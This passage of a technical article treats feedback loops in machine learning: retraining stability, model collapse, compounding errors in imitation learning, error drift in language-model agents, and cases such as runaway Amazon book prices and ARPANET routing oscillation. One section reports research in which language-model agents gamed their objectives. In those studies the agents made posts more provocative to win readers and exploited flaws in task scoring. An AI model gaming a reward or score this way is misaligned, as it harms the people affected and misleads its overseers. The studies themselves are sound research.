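With e = 0.8, the prediction settles at 5m. With e = 1.2, it grows without limit, and with e = −1.2, it alternates around 0.45m with swings that grow by 20 per cent each round. Perdomo and colleagues use the runaway case to prove that the threshold of 1 cannot be improved in general.

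The operator could instead move only a fraction s of the way to the newly fitted model. The distance from the equilibrium, m/(1 − e), is then multiplied by

1 − s(1 − e)

in each round. For e = −1.2 this is 1 − 2.2s, which lies between −1 and 1 when s is below about 0.91. At s = 0.5 the swings shrink to a tenth of their size every round. For e = 1.2 the factor is 1 + 0.2s, which exceeds 1 for every positive s. At s = 0.1 the distance from the equilibrium still doubles every 35 rounds.

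The two cases differ in the direction of the correction. If the model is displaced from the equilibrium by d, the new data are displaced by ed, so the correction is proportional to (e − 1)d. When e = −1.2, the correction points back towards the equilibrium but is too large, and a smaller step fixes that. When e = 1.2, the data lie further out than the model, so the correction points away from the equilibrium. Slow adaptation failed in Åström's example with a lagging plant because the average correction there also had the wrong sign.

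A slow population has the same effect as a cautious operator. If only a fraction s of the population's response happens in each round, and the operator refits fully to the current data, the factor is again 1 − s(1 − e). Refitting to the average of all past data has a similar effect, because round t then moves the model only 1/t of the way to a full refit on the current data. This stops the alternation. The runaway continues, but the distance grows only as t^0.2, so it doubles each time the total number of rounds increases 32-fold.

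Even in the runaway case, there is a model that correctly predicts the average that results from deploying it. If the operator deployed a prediction of −5m, the average would become m − 6m = −5m. Retraining moves away from this model unless it starts there.

Increasing the curvature of the loss can stop the runaway. Adding a penalty of 0.5θ² to the squared loss changes the rule to θ′ = (m + 1.2θ)/1.5, which lowers the factor to 0.8. The prediction then settles at 3.3m, but the true average is 5m, so the penalty stabilizes the prediction but leaves a permanent error.

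An operator could also estimate how outcomes respond to predictions. Deploying 0 and then 1 would produce averages of m and m + 1.2, from which the operator could calculate that −5m is the right prediction. The operator would then have to stop ordinary retraining, because each round would increase any remaining error by 20 per cent. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops this approach for a wider class of responses by fitting a model of the distribution map, then choosing the prediction model that performs best under it.

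### A stable model can be the worst one

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might do far better on the data that it produces. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its deployment produces, and a model that minimises this risk is performatively optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between any stable model and any optimal one, but the bound can be too large to be useful.

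Miller and colleagues construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. Deploying θ produces the outcome z = Lθ, and the loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Each round of retraining multiplies θ by ρ = Lβ/γ, so θ converges to 0 whenever ρ is below 1. The performative risk is (γ/2 − Lβ)θ². When ρ is above ½, the coefficient is negative, so the risk is highest at θ = 0.

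For example, let β = γ = 1 and L = 0.8, and restrict θ to between −1 and 1. A model at θ = 1 produces the outcome 0.8 and has a loss of −0.3. On those data, θ = 0.8 would have a lower loss of −0.32, so retraining chooses it. After the operator deploys it, however, the outcome falls to 0.64 and the loss rises to −0.192. Each retraining lowers the loss on the current data but raises it after deployment, so the loss climbs toward 0. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the gap in loss between the stable model and the best one would be 30 instead of 0.3.

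Retraining converges when ρ is below 1, but between ½ and 1 it may converge to the worst model. Miller and colleagues prove that when ρ is below ½ and the distribution map meets one further condition, the performative risk is convex, so standard optimisation methods can find the best model.

### Several learners and chaos

Traders who forecast the same price all influence it. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners whose predictions push a shared outcome in the opposite direction. Each learner divides a total weight of 1 among several features, and after each round it shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its error. The learning rate η sets the size of these shifts.

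In their simulation there are two features. If all learners start with the same weights, one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all:

p′ = p/(p + (1 − p)exp(a(p − 0.7))), with a = 20η(1 + K).

K is the learners' total influence on the outcome. In this model, the equilibrium p = 0.7 is both performatively stable and performatively optimal. Near it, each round multiplies a small disturbance by 1 − 0.21a.

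At η = 0.05, a is 1 + K. If each learner has an influence of 1, small disturbances shrink by 11 per cent per round with eight learners and grow by 10 per cent with nine. At K = 14, the multiplier is −2.15 and Piliouras and Yu observed chaos. Starting from 0.2, p takes the values 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34. The learners' loss fluctuated just as irregularly, and estimating the gradient from a limited number of samples did not remove the chaos.

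Piliouras and Yu prove that, for two features and any fixed learning rate, this system becomes chaotic once the total influence is large enough, whether it comes from many weak learners or a single strong one. Their definition of chaos, from Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, requires an uncountable set of starting points where the trajectories from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

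The feedback here is negative, so slower learning helps. Piliouras and Yu also prove that learning converges under mild conditions if the learning rate is small enough. In the simulated example with K = 14, the equilibrium is stable when the rate is below about 0.032. But the safe rate depends on the total influence of all the learners, so a rate that was safe when one learner tested it alone could become unsafe after others joined.

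Full retraining has a similar limit. A 2023 result by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues guarantees convergence if the squares of each learner's factor Lβ/γ add up to less than 1. If every factor is 0.3, the guarantee covers at most eleven learners.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

When ρ exceeds 1, retraining may fail to reach a stable model even though one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for such problems.

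The proof hides a hard problem inside a weak response. Let T be a function whose fixed points are hard to find, and let the data respond to a model x with the average

(1 − λ)x + λT(x).

A model is stable exactly when T(x) = x. If λ is small, the average follows x almost one for one, so ρ is barely above 1. But a small λ also limits the hardness result to accurate solutions. Roughly, finding a model within an error δ of stability is hard when ρ exceeds 1 by a constant multiple of δ.

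The result holds even for squared loss and a linear response, as in the mean-prediction example but with many parameters. If the parameters could take any value, an operator who knew the response could find the stable model by solving linear equations. The difficulty arises when each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, because the operator must then also work out which parameters end up at 0 or 1.

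Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound without any unproven assumptions. For some nonlinear responses, any method that learns about the response only by retraining needs a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Randomising over several models

The difficulty disappears if the operator may randomise. In a stable mixture, the operator draws a model at random for each deployment or each person, and no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that operators can find such mixtures for any distribution map, even a discontinuous one.

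One approach uses online learning algorithms that guarantee low regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. These guarantees hold for every sequence of data, including data that depend on the learner's choices. If the operator runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T deployed models at random, this random mixture is stable to within the regret divided by T. For convex losses this error falls as 1/√T, and for strongly convex losses it falls roughly as 1/T. The proof also works for several learners at once.

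The jumping outcome from earlier illustrates the result. When the model is retrained on only the latest data, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1, and its loss is 1 in every round. Always predicting ½ on the same data would have a loss of ¼. Retraining on all past data has low regret. Starting from 0, its next predictions are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. The average loss approaches ¼, so no fixed model would have done noticeably better.

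Reaching an error of 0.001 this way could take about a million deployments for a general convex loss, ignoring constant factors. A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number to about d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the error. With ten parameters and the same error, that is about 70 deployments.

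The method uses each deployment to narrow down the models that could still beat the mixture. The gradient on the resulting data shows that the deployed model does at least as well as every alternative on one side of a plane. The algorithm discards those alternatives, deploys a model from near the middle of the remaining region, and repeats until almost none of the region is left. It then weights the deployed models so that no alternative beats the mixture by more than δ. A lower bound in the same paper shows that no method can use far fewer deployments when δ is small. However, a network with millions of parameters would need far more deployments than an operator could carry out.

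The second paper also shows that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model, even at ρ = 1, where retraining can fail. Both papers assume a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. The second paper gives a non-convex example in which some fixed model beats every possible mixture by at least 0.25.

### What a stable mixture promises over time

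The guarantee concerns average loss, so the data may never settle. In the jumping example, the predictions approach ½ but the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1. An operator would see no reason to replace the model, even though outcomes would keep reversing for the people it affects.

A runaway can also end at a stable model if the parameters are kept within a bounded range, as the convergence rates require. In the mean-prediction example with m = 1, e = 1.2 and θ restricted to between −10 and 10, gradient descent starting from 0 raises the prediction to 10, where the true average is 13. No allowed prediction is closer to 13, so the model stays there with a permanent error of 3. If the limits were ±100, the prediction would end at 100 and the true average at 121. A prediction of −5 would match the true average exactly and is allowed in both cases, but gradient descent moves away from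 it.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning procedures "do not produce runaway feedback loops". They mean loops in which an operator keeps replacing models because each one poorly fits the data it has shaped. Their theorem limits the benefit of switching to any fixed model, but not how far the population moves before that happens.

The first paper extends the theorem to environments with memory, where the data may depend on every model deployed so far. Low regret then guarantees that the sequence of deployed models does about as well as any fixed model on the data that arose. This comparison holds the data fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different model might have led the environment to a better state.

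### Data from outside the loop

Some of an operator's data usually come from people or events that the model does not affect. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) analyse retraining when a share α of the data comes from these outside sources. The contraction factor becomes (1 − α)Lβ/γ. In the runaway example with e = 1.2, retraining converges if the outside share is above one sixth. Outside data can reverse the direction of a correction, whereas a smaller step only shortens it.

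Just above this limit, the result is very sensitive to the outside data. If the outside mean changes by 1, the stable prediction changes by

α/(1 − (1 − α)e).

This is 5 at α = 0.2 and 1.25 at α = 0.5. If the outside source keeps changing, the stable model keeps changing too, and retraining lags behind it.

Lee and Zrnic tested how the share of outside data affects retraining, using a simulation based on credit records from 30,000 people. In the simulation, some people changed their features in response to the model. When the outside data stayed the same, a larger share of it brought the retrained models closer in performance to the stable ones. When the outside data changed at random in every round, a larger share widened the gap.

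### Generative models trained on their own output

The data that developers collect to train models now include text and images from earlier generative models. In the simplest version of this loop, each model learns only from its predecessor's output. The distribution map then returns the model's own distribution, so in the mean-prediction example m is 0 and e is 1. At this threshold every model is stable if the data are unlimited, and nothing pulls the sequence back towards the original data.

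With limited data, errors therefore accumulate. Suppose each generation estimates a mean from n samples with variance σ². Each estimate adds an independent error with variance σ²/n, so after k generations the total error variance is kσ²/n. If the model also estimates the spread by the usual maximum-likelihood formula, the expected variance of its output falls by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value after 100 generations and to 0.7 per cent after 500. Rare cases disappear sooner. A sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of missing a category that makes up 1 per cent of the data. If the sample misses it, a model that copies the observed frequencies can never produce that category again.

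Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed this loss of variety, known as model collapse, in several kinds of model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned each generation of OPT-125M, a small language model, on text produced by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

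In the mean example, a small share of real data is enough to stop the error variance from growing without limit. If 10 per cent of each generation's data are fresh real samples, the factor falls from 1 to 0.9, so the error variance levels off at about 5.3σ²/n.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing them. For linear regression, they proved that the test error grows in proportion to the number of generations when each new data set replaces the last, but stays bounded when the data accumulate. In the mean example, generation t then changes the estimate by only 1/t of its new sampling error, so the total error variance is

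(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)(σ²/n),

or about 1.64 times the error of the first model. They found the same contrast in language models trained on short stories and in generative models of molecules and faces. Accumulation stops the drift without correcting the errors already made, because the early mistakes remain in the pool.

Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute with each generation. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each generation on a random sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, whereas it deteriorated rapidly when synthetic data replaced the real data.

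*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) finds that synthetic data can cause collapse even when they make up only 1 per cent of the training set. This is compatible with the results above because Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the error stops falling as the data set grows, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that the error keeps growing over generations. For example, if 1 per cent of the data have a mean that is off by one standard deviation, the combined estimate is off by 0.01 standard deviations however many data the developer collects. That equals the typical sampling error with 10,000 clean data points, so beyond roughly that size, more data of the same mixture improve the estimate little.

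## What happens when a model trained on recorded data begins to act?

When a model is trained once and then acts, its actions affect the data it receives at the next step, while its weights stay fixed. With repeated retraining, a model's influence on its data affects it only at the next deployment. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A small mistake moves the car towards the edge, where the network makes larger mistakes because it has less training data for that situation. This compounding error is the central difficulty of imitation learning, in which an agent learns to act from an expert's recorded actions.

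Errors can also build up in a loop that is not unstable. Let d be the car's deviation from the expert's path. If each step multiplies the existing deviation by λ and adds a new error ε, then

d′ = λd + ε.

With ε = 0.01, the deviation after 100 steps is 0.1 if λ is 0.9, 1 if λ is 1, and 26 if λ is 1.05. In the first case, the deviation has levelled off. In the second, it keeps growing, but only because the network keeps making new errors. Only the third loop is unstable in the strict sense, because the deviation would keep growing even if the network made no more errors.

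### Why mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on a learner's extra loss relative to the expert it imitates, which grows with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps in the task. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε. In the worst case, the learner never recovers and incurs a loss of 1 at each of up to T remaining steps. Summing over T steps gives an extra loss of at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes did not affect later situations.

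Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, whose formula fits a simple case. A model must keep repeating a binary digit by copying its own last output, and it copies wrongly with probability ε. The chance that the digit is wrong after t steps is

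[1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ]/2.

At ε = 0.01, the error rate is 1 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the tenth and 43 per cent at the hundredth. Over 100 steps the model makes about 29 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if it always received the correct previous digit. The number of mistakes at first grows with the square of the horizon, but the error rate levels off at one half. Errors accumulate, but the system is not unstable, because the effect of the starting digit fades at every step.

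### Labelling the situations that the learner visits

More recordings of the same kind don't help much, because the expert rarely makes the learner's mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), has the learner act and the expert say what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. It adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the process.

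The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on the pooled data. The constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a driver can recentre the car within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action causes an irreversible crash, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². The guarantee needs roughly uT rounds. Like Farina and Perdomo's result on retraining, it depends on low regret, and it covers the best policy in the sequence or one picked at random, but not necessarily the last.

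Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A linear model chose the steering five times per second from a small colour image. Training only on a human player's laps did not reduce falls, even as the researchers added more laps. With DAgger, each round added one lap, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. In a Super Mario game, the model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free.

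The method requires an expert who can label unfamiliar situations, and a partly trained policy has to act in the real environment to reach them. Letting the expert take some of the early actions reduces how much the policy has to act before it is fully trained. In Mario, this also slightly increased the average distance travelled, from 2,980 to 3,030 out of about 4,250.

DAgger made less difference in a handwriting task in which a model used its prediction of the previous letter to help recognise the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. The feedback was weak because only a small part of the input depended on the model's earlier output.

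### Exponential growth in a stable environment

The T² bound counts an action as correct only if it matches the expert's exactly. This makes sense for discrete actions such as button presses, but a network that chooses a steering angle will almost never match the expert to the last decimal place. Its ε is then close to 1, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors in such problems can grow exponentially. For some problems, the error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. The result holds under conditions that seem favourable:

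- The environment contracts without any control, and also under the expert's control.
- The expert and the environment are smooth and deterministic.
- The learner sees only the expert's recordings and does not know the environment's equations.
- The learner's policy is smooth and has no memory, and any randomness in it does not depend on the state.

At the centre of the proof is a pair of environments that the recordings cannot tell apart. With one choice of the proof's parameter, environment A is

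x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v,

and environment B is

x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u, y′ = 0.2y + v,

where u and v are the agent's actions. Both are stable on their own. The eigenvalues are 0.8 (twice) in A, and −0.9 and 0.2 in B.

In the relevant recordings, x is always zero. Each environment has its own expert, but when x is zero both experts choose u = −0.6y and v = 0. This keeps x at zero while y shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, so the recordings from A and B are identical. A smooth learner that copies them will choose u = ax − 0.6y near x = 0, but the data don't determine the coefficient a.

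If x moves slightly away from zero, each step multiplies it by 1.4 + a in environment A and by a − 0.9 in environment B. A is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the deviation grow by 15 per cent per step in both environments, or about 1,100-fold in 50 steps.

An agent that did nothing would be safe in both environments. In A, a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back. Copying the expert's −0.6y cancels this restoring effect. The expert in A compensates by also applying −1.4x, but this correction never appears in the recordings because x is always zero. The full construction adds a region where the learner can only approximate the expert's actions, and this causes the first small deviation in x.

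This is instability in the strict sense because the deviation grows without any new copying errors. As with the reservoir readout, the data do not include the number that determines stability. However, the theorem is a worst-case result and does not show that ordinary robot tasks contain such pairs.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated version of the hard problem. During training, the policies' error on held-out recordings fell while their error when acting rose, as also happened for a time in Ger and Barak's network trained in open loop. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy because the stable environment damped their effects.

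### Ways round the exponential bound

The construction can fail if any one of the restrictions on the learner's policy is relaxed. A policy with memory could use the response of x to a single action to identify its environment and then choose a accordingly, which is a simple form of adaptive control. A policy can also choose at random between two opposite corrections whose size depends on the state. At each step, it has an even chance of removing the deviation or enlarging it, so large errors become rare but severe.

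Many robots use another remedy, called action chunking. The agent plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking at new observations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that long enough chunks keep the error in operation within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. This guarantee holds only if the environment is stable on its own and the agent executes each whole chunk, rather than predicting many actions but observing again after each one.

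The pair of environments shows why chunking works. Suppose the agent mistakes environment B for A and copies the expert for A. If it observes at every step, each action multiplies the deviation in x by −2.3. If it observes only every 20 steps, it makes one bad correction and then leaves x alone, expecting it to be zero. The environment's own decay reduces the deviation to less than 40 per cent of its original size before the agent observes again. The same holds if the agent mistakes A for B. Chunking in effect opens the loop most of the time, so the agent also reacts late to outside disturbances.

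If the environment is unstable without control, chunking no longer helps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some high-dimensional problems of this kind, every method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings can make errors that grow as 2ᵀ. Avoiding this requires different data. Zhang and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended, so the recordings include recoveries from small deviations. In the example, they would reveal the correct a.

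Adding noise while recording the expert takes only one round of data collection, and the learner never has to act during training. Some recordings must stay free of noise, because a learner trained only on disturbed runs can keep an error that depends on the size of the noise. The noise most strongly excites the directions in which the expert's loop amplifies disturbances, which is where errors are most likely to compound, so it need not provide persistent excitation in every direction.

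### A frozen network and an oscillating joint

Lippi distinguishes three errors in a network that moves from recordings to operation. The first, the identification error, can arise because an unstable machine needs a controller while engineers record it. That controller reacts to disturbances, so the network can mistake the effects of noise for properties of the machine. The second, the action error, arises when the deployed network moves the machine away from the recorded states. The third, the tracking error, remains when a network keeps learning but lags behind the best weights as they change.

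The experiment simulates a robotic joint as a Duffing oscillator, a system whose stiffness changes with its position:

x′ = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + noise.

A conventional controller reacts to the joint's position error and the error's rate of change. A network with eight hidden neurons adds a correction learned from 150 samples of a small movement with an amplitude of 0.3. At that amplitude the cubic term is at most 0.004, so the network is very unlikely to learn it. The joint then has to follow a much larger movement.

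With frozen weights, 64 of 100 runs diverged. The table gives the average squared tracking error in the other 36, so it understates how badly the frozen network performed.

| Controller | Squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With continually updated network | 0.0044 |
| Continual updates, slow learning | 0.710 |
| Continual updates, fast learning without clipping | 19.3 |

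Gradient clipping limits the size of each correction to the weights. Without it, the joint's typical error was about 4.4, close to the simulated position limit of 5. Lippi attributes this to a loss of time-scale separation, with the network reacting to movements before they had settled. But the run without clipping also used an aggressive learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping. The average for slow learning is also hard to interpret, because its variance of 14 suggests that one or two runs near the position limit account for most of it.

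Lippi's formula does not predict the 64 failures, because it gives a bounded shift only while the conventional controller keeps the loop stable, which in this experiment it does only for small movements. With the target at zero and the network off, the printed equation gives an unstable equilibrium at a position of about 1.9, beyond which the cubic term overpowers the conventional controller. A bounded shift can push the joint past this point, after which it runs away. This instability comes from the joint and the conventional controller, and the network's error only triggers it. Because of the position limit, it is also unclear what Lippi counted as divergence.

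The experiment does not show how much of the shift came from the network's own actions, because the operator had also asked for a larger movement than any in the recordings. A method designed to remove the identification error still had a tracking error of 0.212 once Lippi froze its weights. A classical adaptive controller had an error of 0.0062, almost as low as that of the continually updated network. Continued adaptation therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of a neural network.

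### When a language model's context is the agent state

A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, but its context, the text that the model reads before each output, fills with its own earlier outputs and the results of its actions. The context is therefore the agent state. The agent's outputs affect the same model within a single task, whereas in model collapse a model's outputs affect later models through training.

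Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied this loop in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by placing language models in simulated text environments. Each model received a task, acted, and saw the results before acting again. For example, an agent tasked with gaining more readers might reread its earlier posts, see which attracted attention, and make the next ones more provocative. The researchers found that repeated feedback raised both the score the model was pursuing and the harmful side effects, a pattern they call in-context reward hacking. The feedback could refine a single output or the model's overall approach to the task. Neither different prompts nor larger models solved the problem.

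*Honesty to Subterfuge* later found similar behaviour in models that repeatedly reflected on their earlier attempts. It reported that GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller versions of both could learn in context to exploit flaws in a task's scoring, without any training on such tasks. Both studies show that feedback can push behaviour in a harmful direction. But a rise in harmful behaviour over several rounds does not establish instability, because it might level off later.

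Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured one trip around such a loop more directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no errors. At a constant error rate of 1 per cent per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

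To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then tested accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update relative to the previous total, even if it was wrong, so an inherited error did not count as a new one. More errors in the history led to more new errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

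The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes models less likely to continue the pattern in their context. The reasoning models' context also excluded their earlier reasoning, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. For models that answer directly, removing older turns from the context reduced the effect, but asking them to check their work did not fully eliminate it.

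### Does the drift grow or level off?

Self-conditioning shows that feedback exists, but not that the loop is unstable. The earlier model of an agent's written memory also applies here, where p is the share of wrong answers in the history and e₀ + κp is the chance of a new error. The error rate settles if κ is below 1, but if κ is above 1, the low error rate is unstable and errors become more frequent until the agent's response to them flattens out. Even then, the error rate stays bounded because p cannot exceed 1.

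In a short experiment, a stable loop can look like a runaway one. Each new answer changes p less as the history grows, so the distance from the final error rate shrinks only as t^(κ − 1), where t is the number of turns. Halving this distance takes four times as many turns when κ is 0.5 and about a thousand times as many when κ is 0.9. The error rate could therefore rise throughout a long task even if the loop would eventually settle. The slope of the error rate against the share of injected errors gives an estimate of κ, and the loop is stable if this slope is below 1, even if it is positive.

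*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. This could mean that the loop has a second stable state at a high error rate, or that it recovers too slowly for the test to detect. The 2026 paper also separates the parts of a long task, because they can fail differently and an overall accuracy score would hide the difference. A counter that the model wrote out did not slip, but in an experiment by Pai and Xian with 196 dependent tool calls, the model lost track of a round number that it had to keep implicitly.

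The software around the model also affects the loop, because it selects what enters the context, checks outputs and handles failed tool calls. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call this software the harness and treat it as the controller of a closed loop. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of a software benchmark's tasks with one harness and 55.4 per cent with another. They call a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases, and they define context drift as the difference between the current and original contexts.

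Neither definition establishes whether a loop is strictly unstable. An agent may have to move away from its goal temporarily, such as by taking apart a program before repairing it, and its context also changes when it gathers useful information. The paper attributes stability to the harness alone, but Sinha and colleagues found that models reacted differently to the same kind of error-filled history. Stability depends on both halves of the loop, as in the two-variable example. The benchmark scores do not provide the constants that Eslami and Yu's stability condition requires.

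A direct test would start two copies of an agent on the same task, one with a clean history and one with injected errors, and let both continue on their own outputs. If their error rates converged, the effect of the injected errors would be fading. If the rates stayed apart or moved further apart over a long run, the earlier errors would be causing new ones.

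## What has been observed in deployed systems?

Engineers can rarely restart a deployed system from the same point with a different history, so they have to infer a feedback loop from records, from the effect of changing one part of the loop, or from a simulation. The table shows the loop in four well-known cases.

| Case | Agent state | Action | Observation | Path of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
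| Book prices | Each seller's current price | Posting a price | The other seller's price | The other seller reprices in response |
| ARPANET | Link costs and routes held by each node | Choosing a link for each packet | Delay on each link | Traffic creates queues |
| X-15 | The controller's gains | Moving the tail surfaces | Rotation of the aircraft and motion of the servo | The aircraft and its hydraulics respond |
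| Predictive policing | Recorded crimes in each area | Sending patrols | Crimes that officers find | Officers find crimes only where they go |

### Two booksellers and a price of 23 million dollars

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

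Each rule is stable on its own, because the price would settle after one update if the other seller's price stayed fixed. Together, the rules have a loop gain of about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so the prices doubled roughly every three days.

The recorded prices fit this explanation closely. Starting from profnath's price of $1,730,045.91, the rules give a bordeebook price of about $3,536,674 two rounds later, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give about $23,698,700, and the price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

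The sellers' motives are less certain, because Eisen saw only their prices. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed a higher price to cover buying one if a customer ordered.

Neither pricing rule had a ceiling or factored in the cheap used copies. A fixed reference price could have kept the prices stable, just as outside data can stabilize model retraining. If profnath had based a quarter of its calculation on the $35.54 copy and the rest on bordeebook's price, the loop gain would have fallen to 0.95 and profnath's price would have settled near $180.

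On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. The lower prices did not remove the instability, because under the same rules they would have returned to their peak in about 51 rounds, or seven weeks. In *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the publishing executive Kent Anderson found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. The old factors would have given about $217 after two rounds and $275 after three, so the rules or their timing had probably changed. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out of the contest by 26 April.

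### Routes that chased the shortest delay

Engineers changed the feedback loop in the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and measured the result. From 1979, each switching node measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds, and reported significant changes to the other nodes. Every node then sent packets along the path with the lowest total delay.

*The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) illustrates the problem with two regions joined by two identical links. Suppose most of the traffic uses link A. Packets queue there, the reported delay rises, and all the nodes move their traffic to link B. Link B then becomes congested while link A is nearly empty, so the nodes move their traffic back after the next delay reports. At any moment, about half the capacity between the regions is idle.

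When traffic is light, a link's delay depends mostly on its speed and length, so moving traffic hardly changes the reported delays. When traffic is heavy, queues form and the loop gain rises steeply. In the queueing model that Khanna and Zinky use, delay is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of the link's capacity in use. The effect of a small change in traffic on delay is therefore proportional to 1/(1 − u)², which is 25 times as large at 90 per cent use as at 50 per cent.

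Traffic also shifted sharply in response to reported link costs. A link at 75 per cent use had a reported cost four times that of an idle link, and at that cost an average link lost more than 90 per cent of its traffic. Khanna and Zinky's model has an equilibrium under heavy load, but it is stable only against small disturbances. After a larger disturbance, the link alternates between overload and idleness.

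In July 1987, engineers replaced measured delay with a cost that responded less strongly:

- For a standard land line, the cost stays constant until the link is half full.
- It cannot exceed about three times the cost of an idle link.
- It can change by only a little more than half the cost of an idle link in each report.
- It depends on an average of current and earlier use.

At 75 per cent use, a link's routing cost was now only twice that of an idle link, and the link shed less than 30 per cent of its traffic. New links started at their highest cost, so they took on traffic gradually, but traffic was no longer guaranteed the path with the shortest delay when the network was lightly used. Routes could still oscillate, but the limits kept the swings small.

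Khanna and Zinky compared peak hours before and after the change:

| Measure | May 1987 | August 1987 |
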